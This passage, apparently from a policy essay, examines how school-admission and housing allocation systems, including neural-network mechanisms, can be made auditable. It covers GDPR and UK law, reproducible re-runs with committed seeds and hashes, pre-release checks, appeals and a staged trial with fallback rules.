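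Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, whether the program is a neural network or a lottery. A public authority usually needs a law that permits such decisions and includes safeguards. Swedish municipalities had no such permission in 2020, so Gothenburg insisted that its system only supported human decisions. A change in the law in July 2022 allowed municipalities to automate decisions.

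Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it harder to avoid these rules. In *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned a German credit-scoring agency, the court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A housing agency therefore could not escape Article 22 just by having a caseworker approve every score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A cut-off under DA provides this information. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an authority should check the current text.

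The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made UK law more permissive about automated decisions, but people can still contest them and ask for a human to intervene. In England, the School Admissions Code also requires someone independent of the school to supervise any random allocation, and a fresh draw must be held whenever a place goes to a child on the waiting list. Parents can appeal to an independent panel, which can order the school to admit their child.

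In the United States, federal rules let a public housing authority choose its priority groups, but within each group it must select applicants by date of application or by random draw. The selection method must also leave a clear audit trail. An authority that wanted to use a learned score would therefore have to present it as a way of forming priority groups and include it in a plan that goes to a public hearing. Applicants whom the authority finds ineligible can ask for an informal hearing, but the same rule does not give this right to eligible applicants who are low on the list.

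School districts are subject to state public records laws. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* recounts how New York City at first refused to reveal students' lottery numbers. After parents campaigned under the state's Freedom of Information Law, the city agreed to release the numbers on request after admissions, and later to release them before families apply. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports that specialised programmes in Toronto that switched from selective admissions to lotteries did not disclose the numbers.

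### What families can check together

Families that know their own lottery numbers still see only a small part of an assignment. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller ask how many applicants would have to pool their information to prove that the authority departed from its announced rule. For a serial dictatorship with a known order, two are always enough. Every family ahead of the first one with the wrong place has the right place, so that first family's rightful school still had room at its turn, and a family further down the order now holds the seat. The two families can prove the error by comparing their assignments and places in the order. Two applicants are also enough under the Boston mechanism.

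Detecting a departure from DA may require every applicant's list. In the earlier example, Family 1 preferred school A and Family 2 preferred school B, each had priority at the school the other preferred, and the authority secretly swapped their places. Suppose a third family, Family 3, ranks between them at both schools and got its first choice, school C. Families 1 and 2 compare lists and find that they would both like to swap. But if Family 3 had applied to A first, it would have displaced Family 1, Family 1 would have displaced Family 2 from B, and Family 2 would have displaced Family 3 from A. DA would then have produced the same assignment. Families 1 and 2 cannot rule this out without Family 3's list, and in a larger district they would need every other family's list.

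The result for serial dictatorship is hard to use in practice because the two families who can expose an error have to find each other among 68,000 applicants, who form 2.3 billion pairs. Families don't need to search if the district publishes cut-offs. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) also proposes publishing thresholds to audit allocations when several quotas apply.

*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, by Hakimov and Raghavan, compares cut-offs with a procedure that asks students to apply to one school at a time instead of submitting a full list. Either lets students verify their own match, and using both also prevents the authority from secretly switching to another rule. A laboratory experiment strongly supported both methods. They would be difficult to combine with MenuNet or EMERGENT, which have no cut-offs and need everyone's full ranking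 before they can assign anyone. NeuralSD could use both, but families could check only that the district followed the order the network calculated, and would still have to trust that calculation.

### Running the same program again

For a learned mechanism, the most reliable check is for an outside body to repeat the whole calculation. The district has to fix everything that affects the result before anyone can know whom it will favour:

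1. Before applications open, the district publishes the code, the software versions and a hash of the trained model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
2. After applications close, staff check the lists and priorities, freeze the file and publish its hash.
3. The district then takes its seed, the starting number for all the program's random draws, from a public event that it named in advance, such as the next national lottery draw.
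4. The city's auditors or a university receive the confidential file, confirm the hashes, run the program and report whether every assignment matches.

A district could instead choose a secret seed, publish its hash in advance and reveal the seed later. This stops officials from changing the seed after the draw, but they could still try many seeds before committing to one. If they already know the applicants' identification numbers, trying 1,000 seeds gives them a 63 per cent chance of finding one that puts a particular child first among 1,000. Combining the secret seed with a later public draw prevents this.

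Training offers a similar opportunity, because a designer can train a hundred networks, which will differ slightly, and pick the one that treats a favoured neighbourhood best. The district should publish the rule for choosing among them before training starts. It also has to deal with rounding differences, because the same network can give slightly different numbers on different machines. If a difference changes one student's draw, it can change other students' assignments in turn. Rounding all probabilities to a fixed number of decimals makes this rare, and running both calculations in an identical software environment should prevent it.

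An auditor who has the seed, the model and the file can check every placement, even under EMERGENT, where the result alone is not enough to do so.

A re-run does not show that the rule or the data were right; it would have reproduced Gothenburg's straight-line placements. It also does not cover what schools do afterwards. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) cites an inspector general's audit of Chicago elementary admissions for 2016–17, in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 admissions failed. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but some principals had turned applicants away over attendance or favoured employees' children. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the assignments with actual enrolments.

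Outsiders may have to go to court to get access. The UK Human Rights Blog describes an English case, *Eisai v NICE* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that procedural fairness required a public body to release a fully executable version of the model it had used to assess a drug. The court gave little weight to the body's concerns about cost and confidentiality. Kronblad wanted Swedish courts to go further and shift the burden of proof to the authority, which has the code. If the law required a re-run, parents would not have to sue.

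### When one correction displaces another child

The AI Act expects a human overseer to be able to reverse an output. An official can reverse one person's loan decision on its own, but changing one student's school place can affect other students. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which schools A and B have one seat each. Student 2 gets A by falsely claiming priority, Student 3 gets B, and Student 1 gets nothing. If the district discovers the lie after releasing the results, it can give A to Student 1. But with honest priorities, DA would have given B to Student 2, who ranks above Student 3 there. The district must now either take B away from Student 3, who did nothing wrong, or leave Student 2 without the seat the rules provide. It might choose the second as a penalty for lying, but a clerical error would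 force the same choice even if no one had lied.

The file is much easier to correct before the results go out. Checking every claim is expensive, but Bansal and colleagues show that DA does not require it. At each step, their procedure checks a claim only if it could move the student across a school's cut-off, and the final assignment is the same as with a full check. In simulations with three priority levels, the procedure needed about one check per student, 76 per cent fewer than checking every claim.

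Checks need to include students who end up without places, because their false claims can still affect where others are placed. Suppose Family 1 applies only to A, with a false claim, while Family 2 prefers A to B and Family 3 prefers B to A. Family 1 displaces Family 2 from A, Family 2 displaces Family 3 from B, and Family 3, which has the highest priority at A, displaces Family 1. Family 1 gets no place, so checking only the placed students would miss its false claim. Without that claim, Families 2 and 3 would each have received their first choice instead of their second.

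This saving depends on cut-offs. Under MenuNet or NeuralSD, one false claim could affect anyone's result, so a district using either would have to check every fact that enters the network or accept some errors.

Letting officials adjust placements by hand creates other problems. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an external review found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on case officers. The reviewers found no child in their sample who had been wrongly placed because of this pressure, but instructions had changed during the work, so officers had not treated all cases alike. The authority was therefore right to worry about administrators altering placements, but wrong to respond by hardly looking at the results. It could have let reviewers halt the whole release and correct the inputs without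 letting them move individual children.

### Approval, checks before release and reserved places

An elected board can approve the rule in advance. In Gothenburg, this might have caught the use of straight-line distance, if the board had seen the rule in plain words. City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*, for example, specifies distance along the network of pedestrian and cycle paths, "not public transport, roads or as the crow flies". Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020 internrevision och åtgärdsplan* reports that, after the failure, Gothenburg promised its school politicians more information about school choice and more influence over it. But approving a rule will not reveal a wrong school address in the data. With a neural network, there may also be no plain rule to read, so the board would have to approve the aims, the inputs and a set of test results instead.

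Checking the whole result before release can catch both kinds of error. Officials can count the children placed beyond the distance limit, map the placements, compare them with the previous year's and examine the most extreme cases. They would still miss anything that isn't in the file, such as a medical condition that a parent never mentioned. Only the family can point that out, so families need a way to appeal however good the checks are.

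A child whose appeal succeeds needs a seat. English panels can create one by ordering a school to exceed its admission number, which displaces nobody but makes classes fuller. If many children would have had a place under a correct process, and admitting them all would seriously harm the school, the panel weighs their cases against one another. A district can also hold seats back for appeals. Suppose ten schools with 100 seats each hold back two, and an average of 12 appeals succeed across the district, spread at random. The 20 seats would cover the total number of successful appeals 99 per cent of the time. But the chance that every school has enough seats for its own successful appeals is only 28 per cent, so some families would probably win an appeal and still not get the right school. Holding back more seats makes more children wait. After the appeals, the district can offer the unused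 seats down the waiting list in the announced order.

If an error affects hundreds of children, reserved seats are not enough and the district has to run the whole assignment again. It should set a date after which it will not rerun the assignment, because by then families will have turned down other schools and arranged transport.

### A staged introduction in one district

Suppose a district places 6,000 children a year by DA with a single lottery, and is considering a learned mechanism that is strategy-proof. Before anyone sees a result, the board publishes what the new mechanism has to achieve, for example 60 fewer unplaced children with no neighbourhood losing more than a stated amount. Otherwise, the district could judge the mechanism by whichever measure came out well.

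In the first year, the district replays past applications through the new rule, as described earlier, and commissions an audit for manipulation. If the rule doesn't beat both DA and a coin toss between simpler rules on years left out of its training data, the project ends before it affects any family.

In the second year, the district runs both rules on the same real file but releases only the DA results, much as Allegheny County tested its rental assistance model. This shows whether the data arrive in time, whether the auditors can reproduce the result and how long the checks take. Like the replay, it cannot show how families would respond to the new rule. The district should publish totals but keep each family's result under the new rule confidential, because families who learned that they would have done better under it would lobby for it, whatever its overall merits.

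In the third year, the district runs a limited trial. It cannot assign each family to a rule at random, because families under both rules would compete for the same seats. It can divide the trial by area if few families apply across the boundaries. Suppose it forms four pairs of similar areas and uses the new rule in one area of each pair, chosen at random. If the rules were equally good, the new one would still do better in all four pairs one time in 16. A second year with the rules switched between areas would give better evidence, although the same schools would probably be popular again. Families need to know which rule covers them before they apply. In the EU, the district could ask to run the trial in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI. Each member state should have at least one by August 2, 2027.

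The board should also agree in advance when to stop. The limits in the next table are examples.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 200 files contains an error that affects priority | Check all the files before drawing the seed |
| The auditors' re-run does not match | Release the DA results if nobody finds the cause within two days |
| A school exceeds its legal capacity | Release the DA results |
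| Children are placed beyond the distance limit at schools they did not list | Release the DA results if DA places fewer of them there |
| Appeals reveal more than 20 errors in applying the rule | Return to DA next year |

To test the first limit, staff could check 600 randomly chosen files. If they find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 200 files contain an error. They should do this before the draw, because anyone who corrects a file afterwards knows whom the correction will help.

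DA is a good fallback because the district can run it on the same lists within hours, but this works only if families ranked schools honestly. Under a mechanism like EMERGENT, some families might have misreported their preferences to get a better place, and the district would then be running DA on false rankings.

The fallback can also give families a reason to lie about their preferences, even if both rules are strategy-proof. Suppose the district switches to DA whenever the new rule leaves more than 300 children unplaced, and a family would do better under DA. If the count is exactly 300, the family might push it to 301 by changing its list. One family could hardly plan this, but a group of fifty might, so the auditors should test whether a group could trigger any limit that depends on the assignments. Families can't trigger the fallback by making a re-run fail, because no list can make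 two runs of the same program disagree.

If the trial succeeds, the board can approve the mechanism for a fixed period, such as three years, after which the district returns to DA unless the board approves it again. Retraining the network within that period produces a new mechanism, which needs a new replay and a new silent run. The district should keep its files and logs until all appeals and audits have ended. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Gothenburg's auditors took more than ten months to report.
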